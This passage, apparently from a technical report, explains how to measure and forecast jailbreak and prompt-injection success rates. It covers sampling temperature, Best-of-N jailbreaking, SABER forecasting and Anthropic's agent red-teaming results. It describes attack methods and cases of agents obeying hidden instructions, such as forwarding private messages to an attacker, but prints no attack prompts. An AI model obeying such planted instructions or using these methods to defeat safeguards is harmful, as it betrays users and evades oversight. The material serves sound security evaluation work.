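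Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 tries per request. They sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at temperature 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original evaluation, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they support the recommendation that anyone who tests a new jailbreak over many tries should show that it beats resampling the unaltered request the same number of times.

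The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the relevant usage policy in one case, might do so in seven, and would not in two. Harmless requests also inflate the rates for the jailbreaks, so they distort the 83% figure more than its comparison with those rates.

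The other problem is the classifier, which came from Huang and colleagues. A later experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter model shows how much it can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, 100 times each without any jailbreak. They used temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The share of requests with at least one success depended on who was judging:

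| Judge | ASR@100 |
|---|---|
| Search for common refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with a detailed scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases will count such text as a success, and it will nearly always find some among 100 responses.

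Under the stricter judging, repeated sampling still succeeded on roughly four in ten requests. In the same study, a single response to each of the 50 requests produced no successes under any of the three automated judges, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the vulnerability. By the rule of three, zero successes in 50 responses is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a request needs only a 0.7% chance of success per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

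### Newer models

Developers have changed their safety training since Llama 2 was released. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test, on seven open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and three versions of Google's Gemma 4. They took the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten responses to each at three temperatures, and counted the requests for which at least one response was coherent and not a refusal.

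| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

The rate rises with temperature in every row. Llama 3.1 is the most reliable of the seven models at temperature 1.0, but Gemma 4 12B overtakes it at 2.0. These are not attack success rates, because a response that does not refuse may contain nothing harmful, and some of the requests were innocent ones that the models had refused by mistake. Howard and colleagues also started with requests that greedy decoding refused, so their figures cannot show the opposite cases, in which greedy decoding complies and sampling sometimes refuses.

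Larsen did not select requests in this way, and the results look much like those for the larger Llama 2 model. Across the four small models, the share of requests whose verdict changed across five runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that some of the drop in compliance reflects less coherent text, not better refusals. Over all 20 runs, 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs produced full compliance at least once, an ASR@20 of 13%.

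Monteuuis and colleagues seem to contradict this, advising that testers need not report the target model's temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 changed their success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. On their ten-prompt set, 18 points is less than two changed verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a real trend. A small rise from zero would also have almost no effect on the result under their strict all-or-nothing success rule. Their finding agrees with the flat ASR@1 on Llama 2, but omitting the temperature would be a mistake for anyone reporting ASR@n.

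Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer at a fixed temperature. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on 100 requests and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7. After one response, the attack had succeeded on 20% of requests with Gemma 3 1B and 37% with Llama 3.1 8B. After 50, the rates were 87% and 79%. With 100 requests, the final eight-point gap could be due to chance, but the loss of Gemma's initial 17-point advantage is unlikely to be. Beyer and colleagues attribute the change to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe failures.

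Raising the temperature increases attack success only up to a point. When Beyer and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times each, the success rate peaked at a temperature of about 1.0 and dropped sharply above it because the text became incoherent. At best, resampling succeeded on 65% of the requests. Howard and colleagues also found that, with Llama 3.1's default settings, their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. They got readable text at 2.0 only by switching to a different rule for excluding improbable tokens, which is why the Llama row in their table keeps rising. The temperature at which attacks succeed most often therefore depends on the other decoding settings.

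These other settings can matter too. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes an automated search for harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B. With top-k sampling, the search found a harmful response for more than 90% of requests at every value of $k$ tested, a notably higher share than with top-p sampling. A report that gives the temperature but not $k$ or $p$ is therefore incomplete.

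### Which temperature to use

When the provider fixes the temperature, the tester should use the provider's value. Claude Fable 5, for example, accepts only 1.0. A developer could still test such a model internally at 0, but would then be testing a product that no customer can use. The tester should instead run each prompt several times, because a single response is less reliable evidence at 1.0 than at 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0.

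Larsen recommends three or more responses per request, and five at higher temperatures. That is enough to show how a model usually responds, but red teams are looking for occasional failures. A request that draws one harmful answer in five counts as a refusal under a majority rule. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, a tester who samples three responses has an 86% chance of missing the weakness, and needs 59 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

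When users can set the temperature, attackers can too, so testing at a single value is not enough. Tests at the default temperature show how the model behaves for ordinary users. Nguyen and colleagues argue for testing there and keeping greedy decoding as a control. To account for a determined attacker, the tester should also try higher temperatures, up to the point where the text becomes incoherent, and publish a separate ASR@n for each. If a request counts as broken when an attack works at any temperature, $n$ has to include the attempts at all of them. The comparison with GCG did not count them all. Picking the highest of several measured rates also exaggerates the risk, because that rate is partly due to chance. The tester can avoid this by finding the worst temperature on one set of requests and measuring the rate on another.

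A company that builds its own application on a model may be able to fix the temperature at a low value. Larsen recommends this for safety-critical uses, and the company should then test at that value. A low temperature makes resending the same prompt less useful to an attacker, who can still change the wording. Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep the variety of a high temperature. Their software first checks how the model would begin its reply under greedy decoding. If that is a refusal, the software returns the greedy reply; otherwise it samples normally. At temperature 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of requests, depending on the model, got at least one non-refusal in ten responses, and this method cut the range to between 1.5% and 11.9%. So most of the extra failures came from randomness in whether the model refused.

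Using the same temperature for two different models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Temperature divides the logits, and one model's logits may be more spread out than another's, so a temperature of 1.0 can produce a lot of randomness in one model and little in the other. A customer choosing between two services does better to test each at the temperature it runs at in practice, with the same number of attempts per request. When comparing two attacks on one model, the tester should keep both the temperature and the number of attempts the same.

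## Success as attempts grow: Best-of-N sampling

A fair comparison needs the same number of attempts on both sides, but a tester may have measured the success rate at a hundred attempts and need to know it at a thousand. Estimating it requires knowing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) traced this growth up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the forecasting methods described below all start from its curve.

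### The measured curve

The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and set the temperature to 1. For each request, a program kept sending automatically varied versions until a judge model flagged a response or the attempts ran out. The researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand, because a judge's false positives accumulate as the number of attempts grows. They counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

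With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the way they rise with more attempts is of more lasting interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, when each was asked once without variation. The attack reached 41% within 100 attempts per request and needed another 9,900 to reach 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and broke half of the requests.

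Some of this rise comes from varying the request and some from repeating it. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the varied requests reached an ASR@500 of 68%, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered requests. On GPT-4o, they reached 56%, 22 times the unaltered rate. Variation also made the attack less dependent on temperature. At temperature 0, it still worked on every model, though its success rate on text requests fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

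The ASR rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000, much more slowly than it would have if every request had the same success probability. In that case, an ASR@100 of 41% would mean a 0.53% chance of success per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would be enough to break 99.5% of the requests.

### Why the average falls slowly

In what follows, $N$ is the number of attempts that a published rate refers to, and the surviving share is the share of requests that no attempt has broken, $1-\text{ASR@}N$. Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly follow a power law, with constants $a$ and $b$ that they fitted separately for each model:

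$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in $N$ divides the left-hand side by the same factor. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side nearly equals the surviving share.

For a single request, by contrast, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because of how their success probabilities are distributed near zero.

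In a hypothetical example of this mechanism, half of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 1%, and an eighth have 0.1%, with the share halving each time the chance falls tenfold.

| Chance per attempt | Share of requests | Survive 10 attempts | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 | Survive 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0% | about 0% |
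| 1% | 25% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 6.25% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| All, including harder groups | 100% | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Each group's surviving share drops sharply once the number of attempts passes a certain point. By then, most survivors are in harder groups, whose shares have barely begun to fall. The surviving share of the whole list therefore halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

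Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. For large $N$, and under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. The theorem also accounts for an exception in the data, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. They found that the attack could break every request on that model within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

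Hughes and colleagues made forecasts by fitting the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to the end of each test (10,000 attempts for text, 7,200 for images and sound). The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain what is wrong with fitting a line this way. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at values of $N$ larger than the tester has measured.

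### Estimating ASR@N within the measured attempts

Suppose a tester makes $n$ attempts on every request and wants ASR@$N$ for some $N$ no larger than $n$. The obvious method is to take the observed success rate for a request, $\hat p = c/n$, where $c$ is the number of successes, and plug it into $1-(1-\hat p)^N$. This gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, met the same problem when measuring how often a model solves a programming task in several tries, and used this estimator instead:

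$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $N$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$ on record, all failed. The recorded attempts are independent, so any group of $N$ has probability $(1-p)^N$ of containing only failures. The fraction averages over all such groups, so its expected value is exactly $(1-p)^N$, and the estimator is unbiased. The tester computes the estimate for each request and then averages over the list.

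With one success in ten attempts, the estimator gives an ASR@5 of 50%, since a random five of the ten attempts are equally likely to include or exclude the success. The plug-in method gives $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, because it is equivalent to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so it can draw the same failure twice and miss the success.

The size of the error depends on the model. The hypothetical Model A, with a 1% chance on every request, has a true ASR@100 of 63%, but with 100 attempts per request, the plug-in method gives an average estimate of 47%. The method is exactly right for Model B, whose requests either always or never break, so it makes A look safer relative to B than it is. Extra attempts reduce the bias, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when $n$ is more than five times $N$. Two testers who make different numbers of attempts on the same model can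 therefore get different plug-in values for the same ASR@$N$.

The unbiased estimator requires all $n$ attempts, so a tester who uses it should not stop at the first success. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, then shuffled each request's recorded attempts to simulate further runs. Each broken request's record ends with its only success, so shuffling can only move that success earlier. For example, a request first broken on attempt 1,000 counts as broken within 100 attempts in a tenth of the simulated runs. The early part of their curve, including the 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is therefore probably too high, although the rates at 10,000 attempts are unaffected. This may also be one reason their forecasts were low, because a curve that starts too high rises less steeply than the true one.

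### Forecasting beyond them: the SABER method

When $N$ exceeds $n$, the record has too few attempts to draw a sample of $N$, so the unbiased estimator no longer exists. The plug-in method still gives an estimate, but a poor one. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, then $\hat p = 0$, and the method predicts that no further attempt will ever succeed. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% per attempt, which would make at least one success in 1,000 attempts nearly certain.

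*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a method called SABER. It estimates the distribution of success probabilities across all the requests, and uses it to judge how many of the unbroken requests are hard to break rather than impossible. Kazdan and colleagues had published a forecast based on the same distribution three months earlier.

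The method assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ in the denominator is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Near zero, the density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, the shape in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, so $\alpha$ will be the exponent of the power law. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a larger share of requests have a success probability close to zero.

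The surviving share after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution. Multiplying $(1-p)^N$ by the density only raises the power of $(1-p)$, so the integral is another Beta function:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

The last step rewrites the Beta functions in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large $N$, the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 1$, for instance, it is exactly $1/(\beta+N)$, or roughly $1/N$. The surviving share is then a constant times a power of $N$:

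$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C N^{-\alpha}, \qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

To find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the tester counts the successes $c$ in $n$ attempts on each request. Averaging the usual binomial probability of $c$ successes over the Beta distribution gives the Beta-binomial probability:

$$P(c) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\; n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

A computer then searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no successes now counts as evidence that its success probability is low, not as proof that it is zero.

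The tester has also measured the surviving share at $n$ attempts, which should be about $Cn^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the expression for $N$ by the one for $n$ removes $C$, and $\beta$ with it. This leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored formula:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If ASR@100 is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.3, 40% of requests survive 100 attempts. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by $0.1^{0.3}$, or 0.50, so about 20% survive and ASR@1000 is about 80%. The plug-in method would forecast about 60%, because it predicts that the 40% of requests with no successes will never break and that nearly all the others will.

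Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 would move the forecast only from 75% to 84%. The 60% anchor is also uncertain, but the confidence interval that Feng and colleagues give for the anchored formula accounts only for error in $\alpha$. If the 60% comes from 159 requests drawn from a larger population, its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 67%, which would put the forecast between 76% and 84%.

Fitting the distribution takes few attempts per request. In a simulation with a known $\alpha$ of 0.4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. For a fixed list of 159 requests, they suggest trying all of them and using any remaining attempts for repeats.

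### How well the forecast did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They then randomly drew 100 attempts per request, used them to forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the value calculated from all 10,000 attempts. Over five repetitions, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method.

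The attacks were the random variation of Hughes and colleagues; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is added to a request; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. Four of the combinations, all with the same judge, show the pattern:

| Attack and target | Plug-in forecast of ASR@1000 | SABER forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
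| Random variation on GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random variation on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

SABER also did well with only ten attempts per request. For Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, it forecast an ASR@50 of 93.1%, and the measured rate was 93.3%. The plug-in forecast was 70.6%.

The mean error of 1.66 points measures how well the method extends the curve for the requests used to fit the model. It doesn't include the error from choosing these 159 requests instead of others. Feng and colleagues examined this partly by fitting the model to subsets of the list, and the mean error rose to 2.1 points with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40.

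Most of the remaining errors are also in the unsafe direction. The forecast was below the measured rate in nine of the twelve combinations, including the one with the largest error, 6 points. A developer who relies on such a forecast is more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it.

### When rankings cross

On GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than random variation on the first attempt. Random variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts random variation's success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

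The fitted distributions explain the reversal. The average of a Beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the average chance of success on a single attempt is about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random variation. But $\alpha$ is only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, compared with 0.37 for random variation. Under these fits, 26% of requests have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking on each ADV-LLM attempt, compared with 11% for random variation. ADV-LLM's success rate therefore rises quickly as the easy requests break and then levels off, as with Model B, while random variation continues to break new requests.

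Feng and colleagues get this relationship the wrong way round in one passage, where they write that risk grows rapidly with $N$ when $\alpha$ is small. Their formula implies the opposite. The surviving share is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ means that it falls slowly and an attacker needs many more attempts. Rearranging the anchored formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate $\tau$:

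$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

An attacker who succeeds 60% of the time with 100 attempts would need about 10,000 attempts to reach 90% if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but about 1,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.6. The wording error does not affect the forecasts. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that random variation would reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and it actually took 484.

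In the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, Gemma's early advantage over Llama likewise disappeared as attempts increased. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger swing between two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An attack that rewrites its prompts, using five separate searches and up to 25 responses per request, succeeded on 64% of the 50 requests. DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, succeeded on 32% with one response. When the researchers allowed each attack five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

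Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points, so the number of responses is not the only explanation. Five responses also take more model calls with the rewriting attack than with the other attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates at several numbers of attempts. A tester planning 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini would have chosen the wrong attack based on ASR@1 alone, as would a tester with time for only a few attempts who saw only ASR@1000.

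### Where the curve stops applying

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't always fit. Nine of the twelve combinations passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks. They attribute the three failures to borderline results or to too many requests with observed success rates near 0 or 1. The distribution also implies that every request will break eventually, which is false if a filter blocks some of them every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of the requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. A tester would struggle to estimate $\pi$ from 100 attempts, though, because a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success would almost certainly fail all 100, just as an unbreakable one would.

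In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli attacked two small Qwen2.5 models with 400 requests and up to 10,000 variations of each, and found that the exponent kept rising with $N$ instead of settling. Forecasts made with the Beta method from the first 100 variations typically missed the surviving share by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. Biroli's alternative, which assumes fewer requests with extremely small success probabilities, missed by a factor of 1.2. If the exponent rises, a forecast that holds it fixed will predict too many survivors and therefore too low a success rate, which would fit the low forecasts in Feng and colleagues' test.

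Biroli also shows that the average over any finite list of requests must eventually stop following a power law. After enough attempts, only the hardest request still has a real chance of having failed every time, and the average chance then falls exponentially, as that request's does. Some earlier work had treated this final drop as a property of the model. In Biroli's data, the drop came later for longer lists, so it depends at least partly on how many requests the tester chose.

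Like the basic formula for repeated attempts, all these methods assume that attempts are independent and that each request's probability of success stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable for random variation, because Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which variations worked, so an attacker can learn little from failures. They don't hold for attacks like the tree search that Franco used on Fable 5, where each round builds on the last. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their model.

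Account bans limit the forecast too. If a service closes an account after 50 suspicious prompts, ASR@1000 applies only to attackers with at least 20 accounts. The curve also covers repeated attempts at the same request, so it does not directly give the chance that at least one of many users' different queries will produce a failure.

A fitted $\alpha$ applies only to one combination of attacker, model, judge and request list. ADV-LLM had an $\alpha$ of 0.16 on GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model it was trained on. For random variation on Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the judge lowered $\alpha$ from 0.81 to 0.54. A small change to the attack can also make an old curve useless. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random variation alone, but only 274 when they combined it with an existing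 jailbreak.

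## Rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts: system cards and Gray Swan's tracker

Measuring a full curve of attack success can take thousands of attempts per request. Anthropic's system cards give two or three points on such a curve for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction, for instance by forwarding private messages to the attacker.

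These tests use scenarios instead of requests. Each scenario combines an ordinary task for the agent with a harmful action the attacker wants it to take. The cards break the results down by number of attempts, surface (the kind of work the agent is doing, such as coding or browsing) and whether extra safeguards were on.

### Opus 4.5 against a fixed pool of attacks

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These rates come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models, and it filled the benchmark with competition attacks that had worked on several models.

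The three rates probably cover direct attacks by a malicious user as well as hidden instructions. In a later card, Anthropic reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts for hidden instructions alone, after grading errors in the benchmark were corrected. The three rates also exclude coding, which Anthropic tested separately with a different attacker. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Opus 4.5 failed in 0.3% of coding attempts and in 10.0% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

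The programmer Simon Willison described Anthropic's launch chart, which gives rates at the same three attempt counts for two rival models. The "formula" columns below show what $1-(1-p)^n$ would predict if every scenario shared the model's one-attempt rate and attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Ten: formula | Ten: measured | A hundred: formula | A hundred: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
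| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but far off at a hundred, where it predicts that fewer than 1% of scenarios will remain unbroken, but 37% did. All three figures fit a simple model in which 37% of scenarios never break and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. The one-attempt rate is then $0.63 \times 7.5\%$, or 4.7%. The rate at ten attempts is $0.63 \times (1-0.925^{10})$, or 34%. By a hundred attempts, nearly all the breakable scenarios have broken, which gives 63%.

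Three figures are too few to prove that the scenarios fall into two such groups, but they make a smooth spread of difficulty less plausible, since a Beta distribution fitted to the first two rates predicts about 85% at a hundred attempts. The two-group model fails for Gemini 3 Pro, where it predicts 71% at ten attempts and the measured rate is 60.7%. Gemini's breakable scenarios must therefore vary in difficulty, with some breaking almost at once and others only after many attempts.

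In the surviving 37% of scenarios, every attack drawn from the pool failed, but those attacks were already written, most of them for other models. Someone who studied one of these scenarios and wrote a new attack for it might still succeed, so survival doesn't show that a scenario is safe.

### Attackers that learn

For coding and computer use (operating a screen as a person would), Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from the results of its earlier attacks. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 give Shade's success rates under the headings "1 attempt" and "200 attempts".

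The heading "1 attempt" is misleading, because the 17.8% Anthropic reports under it for Opus 4.6 must be an average over many attempts, probably all 200 on each scenario. The computer-use test appears to have had 14 scenarios, since every 200-attempt rate in it is a multiple of one fourteenth. One try at each scenario could therefore give only 0%, 7.1%, 14.3% and so on. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic labels the equivalent column as a share of all attempts.

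The average success rate over 200 attempts estimates the chance of success on the first attempt if the attempts are independent, but it may not if the attacker learns from earlier ones. Suppose an attacker fails 150 times, finds an opening and succeeds on the remaining 50 attempts. The average is 25%, and the formula for independent attempts gives a 94% chance of a breach within ten attempts, even though the first ten all failed.

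Adaptation therefore makes the gap between formula and measurement hard to interpret. For Opus 4.5 in coding, an average success rate of 0.3% per attempt would imply a 45% chance of a breach in 200 independent attempts, but the attacker breached only 10.0% of scenarios. Perhaps most of the scenarios were very hard to breach. The attempts may also have been far from independent, as in the Fable 5 bounty, if the attacker kept varying an idea that had already failed. Learning has the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed. To separate these effects, a reader would need the results in order, for example to compare the first ten attempts on each scenario with the last ten.

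Most of the learning in the September tests took place beforehand. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The results therefore show how well attacks developed on old models carry over to new ones, but not how quickly an attacker would learn the weaknesses of Fable 5.1 itself.

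Anthropic considers this a deliberately permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and every extra attempt raises their chance of being noticed. The attacker also trained on these scenarios, so its success rate on new ones would probably be lower.

### A stronger attacker, a different result

In the Opus 4.5 system card, Shade never succeeded against the model with extended thinking in computer use, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards. A test that a model passes perfectly cannot measure further progress, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version. On this version, Opus 4.5 with the same settings failed in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts, according to the Opus 4.6 system card published in February 2026.

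Opus 4.6 also failed in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. This test used the new, stronger attacker. The old one had a 0% success rate in computer use against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. VentureBeat contrasted the higher rates with the 0% attack success rate in coding and described the computer-use test as the same attack on a different surface, but the contrast reflects the stronger attacker at least as much as the surface.

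Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for coding, which succeeded in all 40 scenarios against the newer Opus 5, so the earlier 0% in coding is not good evidence of the model family's robustness either.

The computer-use rates are also less precise than they look because they come from only 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them, a difference of three. The 95% Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, respectively. Testing the same scenarios with and without safeguards makes the comparison more precise than these separate intervals suggest, but three scenarios are still few. In the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse in computer use, as the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, which is a better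 guide to whether the safeguards had any effect.

### Attempts against scenarios

The September card gives both denominators throughout. These results are for the stronger coding attacker, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The safeguards are probes that check the material an agent receives for hidden instructions. All four models used extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
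|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. A criminal who plants one hidden instruction and waits is much less likely to succeed when the probes are on, but an attacker who can try 200 times without being noticed will probably still get through, though it will take longer.

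The ranking of models also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. With probes on, Fable 5.1 has the lowest share of successful attempts, but Sonnet 5 has one fewer broken scenario. Success was much rarer in computer use. The attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times on Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, though Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

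Changing the attacker can reverse a much larger difference between two models. The older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger one succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

Part of the reason is that the Fable figures mostly measure another model, Opus 4.8. The coding scenarios often trigger the cybersecurity classifier, which hands the request to Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 were handed over. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

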